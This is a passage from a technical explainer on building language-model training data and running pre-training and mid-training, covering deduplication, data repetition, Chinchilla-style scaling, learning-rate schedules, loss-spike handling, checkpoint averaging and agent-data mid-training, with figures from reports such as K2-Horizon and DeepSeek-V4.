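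The team, from Tencent, based a rule on the accident. Its program splits documents at line and sentence breaks, counts identical pieces across the whole corpus by hashing, and uses the formula to decide how many copies to keep, with fewer for long passages. The team tested the rule by training models with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, on 295 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Applied after document-level MinHash, the rule gave an average score of 52.9 on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.1 for keeping exactly one copy of each piece and 52.8 for a sharded suffix array. The rule's advantage over the suffix array is too small to mean much, but keeping only one copy of every sentence looks too strict.

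### The same content in other words

Semantic deduplication looks for documents that mean nearly the same thing. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), a report on a small model for manufacturing text, describes a method called SemDeDup. An encoder model turns each document into a vector, called an embedding, so that documents with similar content get nearby vectors. A clustering algorithm then groups the vectors, which limits the number of comparisons. Within each group, the program removes documents whose distance to another document is below a chosen threshold.

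Together with MinHash, this removed about 80% of the documents in the manufacturing collection. The distance below which documents count as duplicates has to be chosen carefully. Two independent explanations of why there are two tides a day might have very similar embeddings, and a model could well learn more from reading both than from reading one.

### How much to remove

Penedo and colleagues searched for duplicates across 96 Common Crawl snapshots and kept one copy of everything. They started from the newest snapshot and compared each older one with those already processed. This left 4 trillion tokens and removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots. A model trained on 350 billion of the remaining tokens was barely better than one trained on text with no deduplication, and much worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

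To find out why, the team looked at a snapshot from 2013. It trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived global deduplication and another on 171 billion tokens of the discarded text, which it had first deduplicated separately. The discarded text gave the better model. The surviving text had more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

The likely explanation is that good pages tend to stay online for years. The museum page might be in dozens of snapshots, and global deduplication cuts it to one copy. A spam page that existed for a month has only one copy, which deduplication leaves in place, so spam makes up a larger share of what is left. The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and matched RefinedWeb's scores. Milder global methods, such as keeping one document per web address, all made the results worse. The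 team suspects that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

Wang and colleagues' results were similar. Global MinHash cut FineWeb-Edu from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion, and the average score fell slightly, from 51.9 to 51.5. But both experiments may have been too short to show the harm from leaving copies in. Penedo and colleagues explain that a short run samples so little of a large corpus that it rarely includes the same document twice, even if the corpus is full of copies. In their simulation of a 20-trillion-token corpus with 100 copies of every document, a sample of 1 billion tokens contained almost no repeats, but in a sample of 1 trillion, most documents occurred several times.

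Deduplicating each snapshot separately indirectly gives more weight to pages that persist across snapshots. In *TxT360*, Tang, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) proposed setting this weight explicitly. They deduplicated 99 snapshots and 14 curated sources together, recorded how many copies each document had, and repeated documents according to that number. They report that the resulting corpus of over 15 trillion tokens beat FineWeb on several key metrics. The K2 Team built K2-V2's data in the same way, repeating documents with 2 to 5 copies three times, those with up to 100 five times, those with up to 1,000 eight times, and those with more than 1,000 ten times.

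The highest weight is hard to justify, because the K2 Team itself found that clusters of 1,000 or more are mostly disclaimers and terms and conditions, while small clusters are often pages that someone keeps updating, such as staff lists. The mistake had little effect, since documents with over 1,000 copies made up less than 0.01% of the training mix.

*FineWeb2* (2025), the FineWeb team's dataset for other languages, criticises these weights and bases its own on how often the quality filters reject pages from clusters of each size. For French, the filters rejected an above-average share of pages with no copies and of pages with a great many. The team therefore gave the cluster size with the lowest rejection rate a weight of ten, every size with an above-average rate a weight of one, and the rest values in between. This generally improved the models, including in languages where deduplication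 alone had done little.

The number of copies is still only a rough guide to quality. In *Comparison with DCLM-baseline*, the TxT360 team described a preliminary test with 8-billion-parameter models. After about 800 billion tokens, the model trained on DCLM's classifier-filtered text scored about 36% on MMLU, while the one trained on TxT360 scored close to chance. K2-Horizon uses both global deduplication and classifier grades. When the same text occurs in several sources, it keeps the copy from the highest-ranked source. Mathematics collections and Wikipedia rank near the top, and general web crawls rank last.

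### How many passes still help

Once a developer has a clean set of unique documents, they must decide how many times to train the model on it. One full pass is called an epoch. A widely cited 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that gains shrink after about four epochs, though *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that Microsoft reported gains from up to 12 epochs on synthetic text for its Phi-4 model. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) disputes that one limit applies to all datasets.

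Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text with new text directly. Suppose a model trains for $R$ epochs on $U$ unique tokens and ends up as good as one trained once on $U_{\text{eq}}$ new tokens. The average value of a repeated token is then

$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{RU - U}$$

A value of 1 means repeats were as good as new text, and 0 means they were worthless. In the second epoch, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value fell to one half after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten for those trained on 300.

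They also measured how much worse a model gets when repeats replace new text in a run of the same length. For $N$ parameters, the extra loss in bits per byte was close to

$$\Delta L = 0.02\,z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{(R-1)N}{U}$$

This explains several findings that had seemed to conflict. In a typical setting for the four-epoch result, a model sees 5 unique tokens per parameter four times, so $z$ is 0.6 and the extra loss is only about 0.01. Training a larger model on the same text increases $z$. On a fixed 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the unique text grew in step with the model, the best number of epochs hardly changed.

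How a developer arranges the repeats also matters. Repeating each chunk of data several times in a row raised the loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte, a very large difference, compared with going through the whole dataset before repeating any of it. Concentrating the same number of repeats on fewer documents was slightly worse than spreading them out. Natural duplicates are extremely concentrated, so developers have reason to remove them even if they plan to repeat the data afterwards. Repetition became harmful after fewer epochs for code than for prose.

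These models were far smaller than frontier ones, and Chai and Xiong trained them without weight decay, a common technique that makes repetition less harmful. K2-Horizon's dense 32-billion-parameter model saw about 680 tokens per parameter, and extending Chai and Xiong's formula that far would put the half-value point at about 13 epochs. If that is roughly right, the limits of seven or eight repeats in *Olmo 3* and *MAI-Thinking-1* are somewhat cautious. But the formula only covers how well a model predicts new text. Repeating a good page also makes the model more likely to memorise it, including any name or phone number that the privacy filters missed.

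## Running the main pre-training stage

Once the text is ready, developers choose the model's size, the length of the run and the training settings. A large run costs too much to repeat, so they make most of these choices using formulas and small experiments, then monitor the full run for problems.

### Counting the compute

A common estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

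where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $C$ is the number of additions and multiplications. To predict a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how each weight should change takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model only the active parameters count, so for the K2-Horizon flagship

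$$C \approx 6 \times (23.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.1 \times 10^{24}$$

The estimate leaves out the final conversion into probabilities and attention's comparisons between tokens. Judging by the flagship model's dimensions, these add up to a fifth.

The family's dense 32-billion-parameter model used about twice as much compute as the flagship, because it has more active parameters and trained on 21.9 trillion tokens.

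### Model size against training length

The same amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as much text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion after training over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed the compute, trained models of different sizes and looked for the lowest final loss. Models that were too small lacked capacity, and models that were too large saw too little text. They also fitted a formula to the losses:

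$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. Minimising the total for a fixed $6ND$ gives

$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are close, so the best model size and the best amount of training text both grow roughly with the square root of the compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this is why the best ratio, about 20 tokens per parameter, hardly changes with the compute budget.

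Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%.

Current models are far past this ratio, as the table shows.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Compute (6ND) |
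|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175B | 0.3T | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70B | 1.4T | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Motif 3 (2026) | 13.2B | 12.5T | 950 | 9.9 × 10²³ |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B (2026) | 23.6B | 15.1T | 640 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13B | 32T | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 32B (2026) | 32.2B | 21.9T | 680 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49B | 33T | 670 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

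Hoffmann and colleagues derived their ratio from dense models, so it is unclear which parameters to count in a sparse one. The K2-Horizon flagship was trained on only 40 tokens per parameter if all its parameters are counted. The dense 32-billion-parameter model, where this ambiguity doesn't arise, was also trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The trend predates these models: Llama 3 8B, from 2024, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

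The main reason is the cost of using the model. The ratio of 20 minimises only the compute for training, but every token a model reads or writes afterwards takes about $2N$ operations. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore fixed the quality they wanted and minimised the total:

$$6ND_{\text{train}} + 2ND_{\text{use}}$$

In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model trained at the Chinchilla ratio and expects the model to process 2 trillion tokens in its lifetime. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead would save 17% of total compute. But the developer has to guess demand before training starts.

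For the same training compute, using a smaller model and more text than the ratio suggests raises the loss only slightly. With the flagship's compute, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would suggest a dense model with about 133 billion parameters and 2.7 trillion tokens. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a dense model with 23.6 billion parameters and 15.1 trillion tokens would end within about 0.01 of the same loss, and would need less than a fifth of the compute per token when used. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models at ratios from 10 to 10,000 and found that the loss kept falling throughout, but that formulas fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated the benefit of more text.

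Letting a model try a problem several times strengthens the case for small models. A 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts with the compute a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) added this effect to the formula and found that the best models were much smaller, and trained for much longer, than the Chinchilla rule suggests. All the models they tested had under a billion parameters. Their measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only when there is a way to identify the right attempt, such as a unit test.

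### Settings carried up from small models

The K2 Team could not try several learning rates on the flagship. It tried them on small dense models instead, and *K2-Horizon* reports that the best rate fell roughly with the square root of model size:

$$\eta_{\text{best}} \propto N^{-1/2}$$

A model with four times as many parameters needs about half the learning rate. The family's smallest model, with 0.88 billion parameters, used a peak rate of $8 \times 10^{-4}$. Scaling that to the flagship's 23.6 billion active parameters gives about $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, and the team used $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$.

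The team had assumed they could use the active count for a sparse model, so they tested this on six-layer models with 4 to 128 experts, two of them active. The best learning rate showed no clear trend as the number of experts increased, and it was the same for the sparsest model as for a dense one. The results were noisy, and batch size and training length varied along with the number of experts, so the test could have missed a small effect.

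Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step, so the influence of old updates fades over roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay. For the flagship, this is about 98,000 steps, or 22% of the run. The team chose its decay settings based on this percentage because it can carry over from a short run to a long one.

A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of which way to move the weights and is easier to divide among thousands of processors, but it allows fewer steps for the same amount of text. The K2 Team first planned to use 67 million tokens per batch, close to the 63 million of DeepSeek-V3, which had a similar token budget. To test this plan on three small models, it scaled the batch down with the square root of the token budget and compared the result with a batch about half as large. It tried nine learning rates for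 each combination of model and batch size and kept the best.

| Width of model | Scaled-down batch | Change in training loss from halving it | Change in validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.4M tokens | −2.7% | −1.1% |
| 640 | 1.7M tokens | −5.1% | +0.1% |
| 768 | 2.1M tokens | −3.4% | −0.4% |

Width is the length of the vectors inside the model, which is 6,144 in the flagship. Based on this evidence, the team halved its target batch size to 34 million tokens, which doubled the number of steps to about 450,000. Training losses were clearly lower with the smaller batch, but validation losses, measured on text kept out of training, were only slightly lower, and not at every width. The team did not report testing a quarter of the original size, so an even smaller batch may have been better.

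Other developers use much larger batches, up to 75 million tokens for Motif 3 and 94 million for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both use an algorithm called Muon to update most weights, while the K2 Team used the older AdamW, so the best batch size may differ.

The full-size runs provided a check on the scaling rules. The team trained four of the K2-Horizon models, with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, on the same 22-trillion-token corpus. When the team divided each model's loss by that model's final loss, the four curves nearly coincided throughout training. This division forces only the ends of the curves to match, so the agreement elsewhere suggests that the settings suited all four sizes about equally well, though they may not have been the best possible. The comparison excluded the flagship, which had a different token budget and data mix.

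### Warm-up and the learning-rate schedule

A run starts with a very low learning rate and raises it over the first few thousand steps. The weights are random at first, and the update algorithm has not yet built up the running averages it uses to scale its updates, so large early updates could do lasting damage. The flagship's rate rose ten-thousandfold over 4,500 steps, which used about 1% of its pre-training tokens.

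After this warm-up, many older models lowered the rate along a cosine curve:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

Here $t$ counts steps after the warm-up and $T$ is the planned length of the decay. The smallest K2-Horizon model used this schedule and ended at 10% of its peak rate. Halfway through such a decay, the rate is 55% of the peak.

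The drawback is that the developer must fix $T$ in advance. If the run stops early, the learning rate is still high and the loss is worse than it would be with a schedule planned for that length. This helps explain why the 2020 advice on model size was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs and read off losses partway through, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run.

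Newer models often hold the learning rate constant for most of the run. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a warm-up of 2,000 steps, a long constant phase and, near the end, a cosine decay to a tenth of the peak. The K2 Team kept its flagship model at the peak learning rate until pre-training ended, then lowered the rate during mid-training.

A constant learning rate makes it easier to change plans. After 7.05 trillion tokens, the K2 Team switched the flagship to a new data mix, discarded the update algorithm's running averages, and warmed the learning rate back up to the same peak over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 0.88 before the switch, 1.10 over the next 100 steps and 0.98 at the end of pre-training. The two mixes differ in how predictable their text is, so the higher final loss does not mean the model got worse.

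### Packing documents into sequences

Training sequences have a fixed length, so developers pack several short documents into one sequence to avoid wasting compute on blank space. About nine copies of our museum page would fit into the flagship's 8,192 tokens. Documents longer than a sequence have to be split. In *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, Freeburg (2026) calculates that *Moby-Dick* would become 35 fragments at this length.

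The simplest method joins all the documents into one stream and cuts it at regular intervals, regardless of where documents begin or end. If a cut falls in the middle of the museum page, the model has to predict the second half without seeing the explanation in the first. DeepSeek reduced such cuts in V4 by grouping documents that fit together well.

Packing raises the question of whether a token should be able to attend to other documents in its sequence. A developer can prevent this with a mask, a table that marks which pairs of tokens attention may compare. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) gives the basic rule, which allows a pair only if both tokens belong to the same document. LLaDA2.0 is a different kind of language model that also looks ahead. For a model that predicts the next token, the rule needs a second condition:

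$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j \le i \text{ and tokens } i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the same document} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Without the same-document condition, a page about tides might come after an unrelated recipe, and the model would have to learn to ignore the recipe.

DeepSeek did not use this mask when pre-training V3 but added it for V4. Meta used it for Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it made little difference in ordinary pre-training but was important for very long sequences. That is plausible, since a very long sequence can contain hundreds of unrelated documents; one 256,000-token sequence from the training data for *Motif 3* contained 473.

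Masking also saves compute if the software skips the masked pairs. Nine documents of equal length in a sequence need about a ninth as many comparisons as one document of the same total length. But the amount of work then varies between sequences, and processors that finish early have to wait for the others. Motif Technologies estimated the work in each sequence and distributed the sequences so that every group of processors had a similar load.

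### When the loss jumps

The most visible sign of trouble is a loss spike, a sudden rise in the training loss, which normally falls slowly. Many spikes disappear within a few steps, but after others the loss stays high and the run may not recover.

To count spikes, the K2 Team compared the loss at each step, $y_t$, with the median of recent losses, $m_t$:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}_t}$$

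$\text{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of recent losses from their running median, and the constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A spike begins when $z_t$ exceeds 5 and ends when $z_t$ has stayed below 2 for three steps. Medians are useful here because a few extreme values hardly affect them.

During the run, the team used a simpler monitor. Every 30 minutes, a program checked the latest losses for ten steps in a row above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. If it found them, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble. The team saved checkpoints about every 250 steps, so a restart usually lost little progress. The thresholds only work for a particular range of losses. The flagship's average loss in the second phase never settled below 0.97, so the first condition would have done little to distinguish trouble from normal training there.

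When a restart was not enough, the team rolled the run back to an older checkpoint. It rolled the flagship back 40 times, 29 in the first phase and 11 in the second, and 35 of these rollbacks followed a spike. The longest undid 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens of training. In the first phase, 184 spikes occurred in training that the team later discarded, and 83 remained in the final model's history. In the second phase, 38 spikes were in discarded training and 71 remained.

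Restarting from a checkpoint shortly before a loss spike can fail. In one run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The run restarted from step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked again almost immediately. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past this point. More spikes followed near step 200,520, where the run restarted over forty times from the same checkpoint before a rollback to step 200,000 fixed the problem. The weights in some checkpoints were probably already fragile before the loss showed it. The team deliberately set no limit on repeated restarts because they alert an engineer to a bad checkpoint, but forty seems like too many for that purpose.

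Bad batches of text cannot fully explain the rollbacks. The 7-billion-parameter model needed 43 and the 32-billion-parameter model needed 13, even though both saw the same batches in the same order.

The K2 Team suspects that the constant learning rate caused spikes to continue late in training. In the six runs with a constant rate (counting the flagship's two phases separately), between 43% and 67% of spikes came in the first 40% of the steps. In the smallest model, whose rate fell along a cosine curve, 91% of spikes came in that period. The comparison is suggestive, but the smallest model also differed in size and data.

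The team also checked whether they could predict spikes from the gradient norm, the overall size of the calculated change to the weights. The norm was higher than usual only in the last ten steps before a spike, and that rise may already be part of the spike.

### Treating the cause

When DeepSeek trained V4, it found that rollbacks did not stop spikes from returning. The spikes coincided with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the router seemed to make these values worse. DeepSeek used two remedies.

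The first, anticipatory routing, stops the router's choices from depending on the latest weights. Some steps before the model trains on a batch, the software uses the weights at that point to choose the experts for each token, and stores the choices. When the model trains on the batch, it uses the stored choices for routing and its current weights for everything else. This makes training about 20% slower, so the software turns it on only after a spike and a short rollback, and later returns to normal training.

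The second remedy limits the values inside each expert. An expert multiplies two intermediate results, and the product can become very large. DeepSeek kept one result between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10, which keeps the product between −100 and 100. DeepSeek reports that both remedies stabilised training without making the model worse, but gives no comparison figures and says it does not fully understand why they work.

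Motif Technologies decided against hard limits, arguing that extreme values can be useful to a model and that a value beyond the limit gives training no signal for bringing it back. For Motif 3, it instead added a penalty to the loss for feed-forward outputs larger than 128 in most layers. The penalty grew with the square of the excess. It removed isolated extreme values, but the outputs as a whole kept growing.

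Some failures may not show in the loss. If a router favours a few experts early on, they get more training, which leads the router to favour them even more, while the others stop learning. Motif Technologies therefore compared the number of tokens sent to the least-used expert with the number sent to a typical one. It considered a ratio above 0.7 healthy and one below 0.3 a sign of starvation. When routing in a layer collapsed, engineers replaced its router with a copy from a healthy neighbouring layer, and then saw no further collapses. They also tracked the size of each expert's output weights, because an expert can keep receiving tokens while contributing almost nothing to the result.

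## Mid-training on a smaller, better data mix

The K2-Horizon flagship finished pre-training with its learning rate still at the peak. Mid-training brings the rate down while the model trains on a smaller, better data mix.

### A separate stage or the end of pre-training

Researchers disagree on whether mid-training is a separate stage. Tu and colleagues argue that it is, because developers plan it as a bridge to post-training and deliberately keep some pre-training text in the mix. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, also require some general text, and call the phase continued pre-training if there is none. Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, considers the boundary between the two blurry. He writes that, in practice, "continued pre-training" usually means specialising an existing model, often one from another organisation.

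Some training runs have hardly any boundary between pre-training and mid-training. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a coding model with 320 billion parameters whose learning rate fell from $6 \times 10^{-4}$ to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ late in pre-training, then to $6 \times 10^{-5}$ by the end of mid-training, without rising in between. The share of code had already grown from 40% to 70% before mid-training began. What a stage is called probably matters less than when new data is added and how high the learning rate is at that point.

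### Good data and a falling learning rate

Developers save scarce data for late in training because the model then has less time to forget it and because the loss falls fastest while the learning rate comes down. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) illustrates the second reason with a river valley. A high learning rate carries the weights quickly along the valley but keeps pushing them up its sides, while a lower rate lets them sink to the riverbed.

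But a low learning rate also means small updates, so data added at the very end may hardly change the model. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two learning-rate schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training. The best average score, 38.1, came from adding the data to a schedule that held the rate constant until that last 10% and then lowered it. The same data made the model slightly worse with a cosine schedule, which had already lowered the rate to about 12% of its peak by then.

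*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports a larger comparison of over 250 runs. In one set, a model with 630 million parameters first trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on 21 billion more that included a fixed amount of mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout this second period, spreading the mathematics through the web text gave a lower loss on mathematics than saving it for the end. When the rate stayed constant, saving the mathematics for the end was better. In all 19 comparisons that varied the start of the decay, the best schedules kept the rate high when the mathematics was introduced and lowered it only in the last 10% to 40% of the remaining training.

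*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports that when the learning rate falls to zero, good data works best slightly before the final steps. These experiments used small models and mostly measured loss, but their results all indicate that the advice to put the best data last is incomplete.

### The flagship's mid-training

The K2 Team began mid-training from an average of four checkpoints, taken 1,500 steps apart at the end of pre-training. It raised the learning rate back to the pre-training peak of $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ over 1,250 steps, then lowered it linearly to 10% of the peak over the 1.09 trillion tokens of the first stage. The team kept it there for the three later stages to keep training stable as the sequences got longer. It reused the batch size and weight decay from pre-training, which avoided another round of tuning.

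The agent records in the new data already used the finished model's chat format. The table gives the flagship's scores after each step, as reported in *K2-Horizon*. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and MBPP is a set of short Python problems.

| After step | Learning rate, share of peak | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | MBPP | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% falling to 10% | 89.1 | 70.7 | 81.3 | 85.8 | 85.2 |
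| 2 | 10% | 89.1 | 78.0 | 89.2 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| 3 | 10% | 89.3 | 78.1 | 91.9 | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| 4 | 10% | 89.5 | 84.9 | 92.5 | 93.8 | 92.1 |

The small-model experiments suggest that the team lowered the learning rate too early, since the decay began almost as soon as training on the new data did. But the flagship model gained 14 points on GPQA Diamond and 11 on AIME after the rate had reached its minimum, so it could still learn at a low rate. Longer sequences may explain part of the gain, because they allow longer chains of reasoning.

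Training was also calmer than before, with three rollbacks compared with 40 in pre-training.

### Why averaging acts like decay

Suppose a model has weights $\theta_0$ at the first of four checkpoints, and training then subtracts $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ to reach the next three. The average of the four is

$$\bar\theta = \tfrac{1}{4}(\theta_0 + \theta_1 + \theta_2 + \theta_3) = \theta_0 - \tfrac{3}{4}g_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}g_2 - \tfrac{1}{4}g_3$$

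All but the first checkpoint contain $g_1$, but only the last contains $g_3$, so the average gives progressively less weight to later updates, as a falling learning rate would. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that weighting the checkpoints equally imitates a linear decay and that other weightings can imitate a cosine decay. The match is not exact, because a real decay would also change the parameters from which later updates are computed. In the river valley picture, the checkpoints lie on different sides of the river, and their average is closer to the middle.

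Tian and colleagues tested checkpoint averaging as a replacement for learning-rate decay on a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters that had already seen 10.2 trillion tokens. They trained it on 400 billion tokens of better data, once with a normal learning-rate decay and once at a constant learning rate with checkpoints averaged at the end. The best averaged model scored 63.95 across their benchmarks, and the best decayed model scored 62.67. The span of training that the average covered mattered more than the number of checkpoints in it. They could try many averages with very little extra compute and report the best, which may have slightly raised the averaged model's score.

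Averaging checkpoints also suits runs that put their best data last, because the updates stay large until the end. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a small model trained for about $5,000, describes sorting the data so that better examples came later. The run decayed the learning rate normally, then resumed from a late checkpoint at a constant rate and averaged six checkpoints at the end. The K2 Team's case is less clear because the team raised the learning rate back to its peak right after averaging, which probably undid some of the settling from averaging.

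Developers can also average the weights of models trained on different data. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) describe a 16-billion-parameter model from the chipmaker AMD. They mid-trained three copies on about 100 billion tokens each, with slightly different amounts of science and reasoning text, then took a simple average of the three sets of weights.

| Model | Average on 12 benchmarks |
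|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 77.78 |
| Version 1 | 79.23 |
| Version 2 | 79.11 |
| Version 3 | 79.73 |
| Average of the three | 80.90 |

The average beat the best single version by 1.2 points, and the team didn't have to choose a mix. Making the average took three times as much compute as making one version, so a single run three times as long would be a stricter comparison.

### Agent records and tool outputs

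An agent that fixes software has to work with whole repositories and long logs, which do not fit into pre-training's short sequences. Fine-tuning could cover them, but very long fine-tuning can leave a model with less to gain from reinforcement learning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts such data into mid-training. About 41% of the tokens in NVIDIA's recipe are code changes with the discussion around them, 20% are whole repositories, 20% are ordinary pre-training text and 10% are agent records. The rest is mostly long documents and edit histories. The team saved its best agent records for fine-tuning.

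The team tested each version of the mix by giving the models identical fine-tuning afterwards. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source projects, a model with 30 billion parameters scored 59.7% without mid-training. After 100 billion tokens of mid-training, it scored 60.5% without agent records and 63.5% with them. Agent records made up a tenth of the data but produced most of the gain. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the team warns that differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

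The team also tested whether the model should learn to predict what its tools return. Suppose an agent is correcting the tide table on our museum's website. It writes a command that runs the site's tests, and the computer returns 400 lines of log. The model has to read the log in order to continue, but the developer can leave those tokens out of the loss:

$$L = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

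Here $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that the agent wrote and 0 for tokens that came from a tool. With tool outputs left out, the model scored 37.8% on SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning, compared with 27.5% when they were included. Both scores are low because the team used an earlier fine-tuning recipe. Singhal and colleagues suggest that predicting long, noisy logs takes capacity away from learning the agent's own actions.

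Other developers include tool outputs on purpose, hoping that the model will learn how computers respond. The ten-point loss is too large to attribute to chance, but it comes from one pair of runs that included every tool output. Including only some of them might work better, and *IQuest-Q1* already sets its masks token by token, which would make that possible.

### Preparing for reinforcement learning

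*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) mid-trained seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on about 27 billion tokens each. It compared three data mixes for IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite-3.3.

| Mid-training mix | Code | Mathematics | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 9.0 | 22.6 |
| Mathematics | 2.8 | 36.4 | 17.3 |
| Mathematics and code | 10.7 | 45.0 | 19.0 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 10.6 | 48.8 | 29.1 |

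Improving in a subject mostly required data on that subject, although code data also helped with mathematics. Only the mix with science data beat the 25% that guessing would score on GPQA Diamond's four-option questions.

Some of the benefit appeared only after reinforcement learning. Mistral-Small, the largest of the seven models, scored 22% on GPQA Diamond after mid-training with science data, no better than before. Reinforcement learning then raised its score by 28 points. Runwal and colleagues credit the science data in mid-training, because varying the reinforcement-learning data changed average scores by less than 2 points. A developer who judged the mix by scores taken right after mid-training might have removed the science data.

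When the team skipped mid-training and applied reinforcement learning directly to four of the base models, most still scored near zero on AIME. Reinforcement learning strengthens attempts that succeed, so a model learns little from problems it never solves. The exception was NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, which improved moderately, possibly because its pre-training data had more mathematics. Newer models may therefore gain less from mid-training than the models in *PRISM* did. For example, nearly 17% of K2-Horizon's pre-training corpus is already worked problem-solving.

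The evidence on instruction data is mixed. Tu and colleagues report in their survey that making instructions 1% of the training samples reduces the fine-tuning a model needs and helps reinforcement learning. Liu, Neubig and Xiong tested models of up to 1 billion parameters and found that a 5% share of instructions made almost no difference to the loss after fine-tuning. Code, by contrast, lowered the loss from 2.17 to 1.89 when the fine-tuning task was also code. The models in these experiments may have been too small to show a benefit from instructions, and neither the experiments nor the survey's 1% figure establishes how much instruction data a frontier model needs.

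### Forgetting

A narrower mix can weaken some general skills without lowering the average score. After mid-training on all three subjects, Granite-3.3's average on six general tests stayed at about 66%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 18 points, but three of the other five scores fell by about 5 points each. Training on short sequences can also damage a model's ability to use long texts, and developers can miss this if they don't test for it. After mid-training on the mix of mathematics and code, the model's score on retrieving information from 128,000-token texts fell from 59% to 6%.

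The usual protection against forgetting is replay, keeping some of the earlier data in the mix. Liu, Neubig and Xiong compared a mix of 20% code and 80% web text with a later switch to code alone. The mixed runs did better on code after fine-tuning and lost less performance on web text, even though they trained on only about half as much code. They also started on code much earlier, which may explain part of the difference. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, more replay kept the loss on web text lower under both a constant and a falling learning rate. Whether it also helped with mathematics depended on the schedule.

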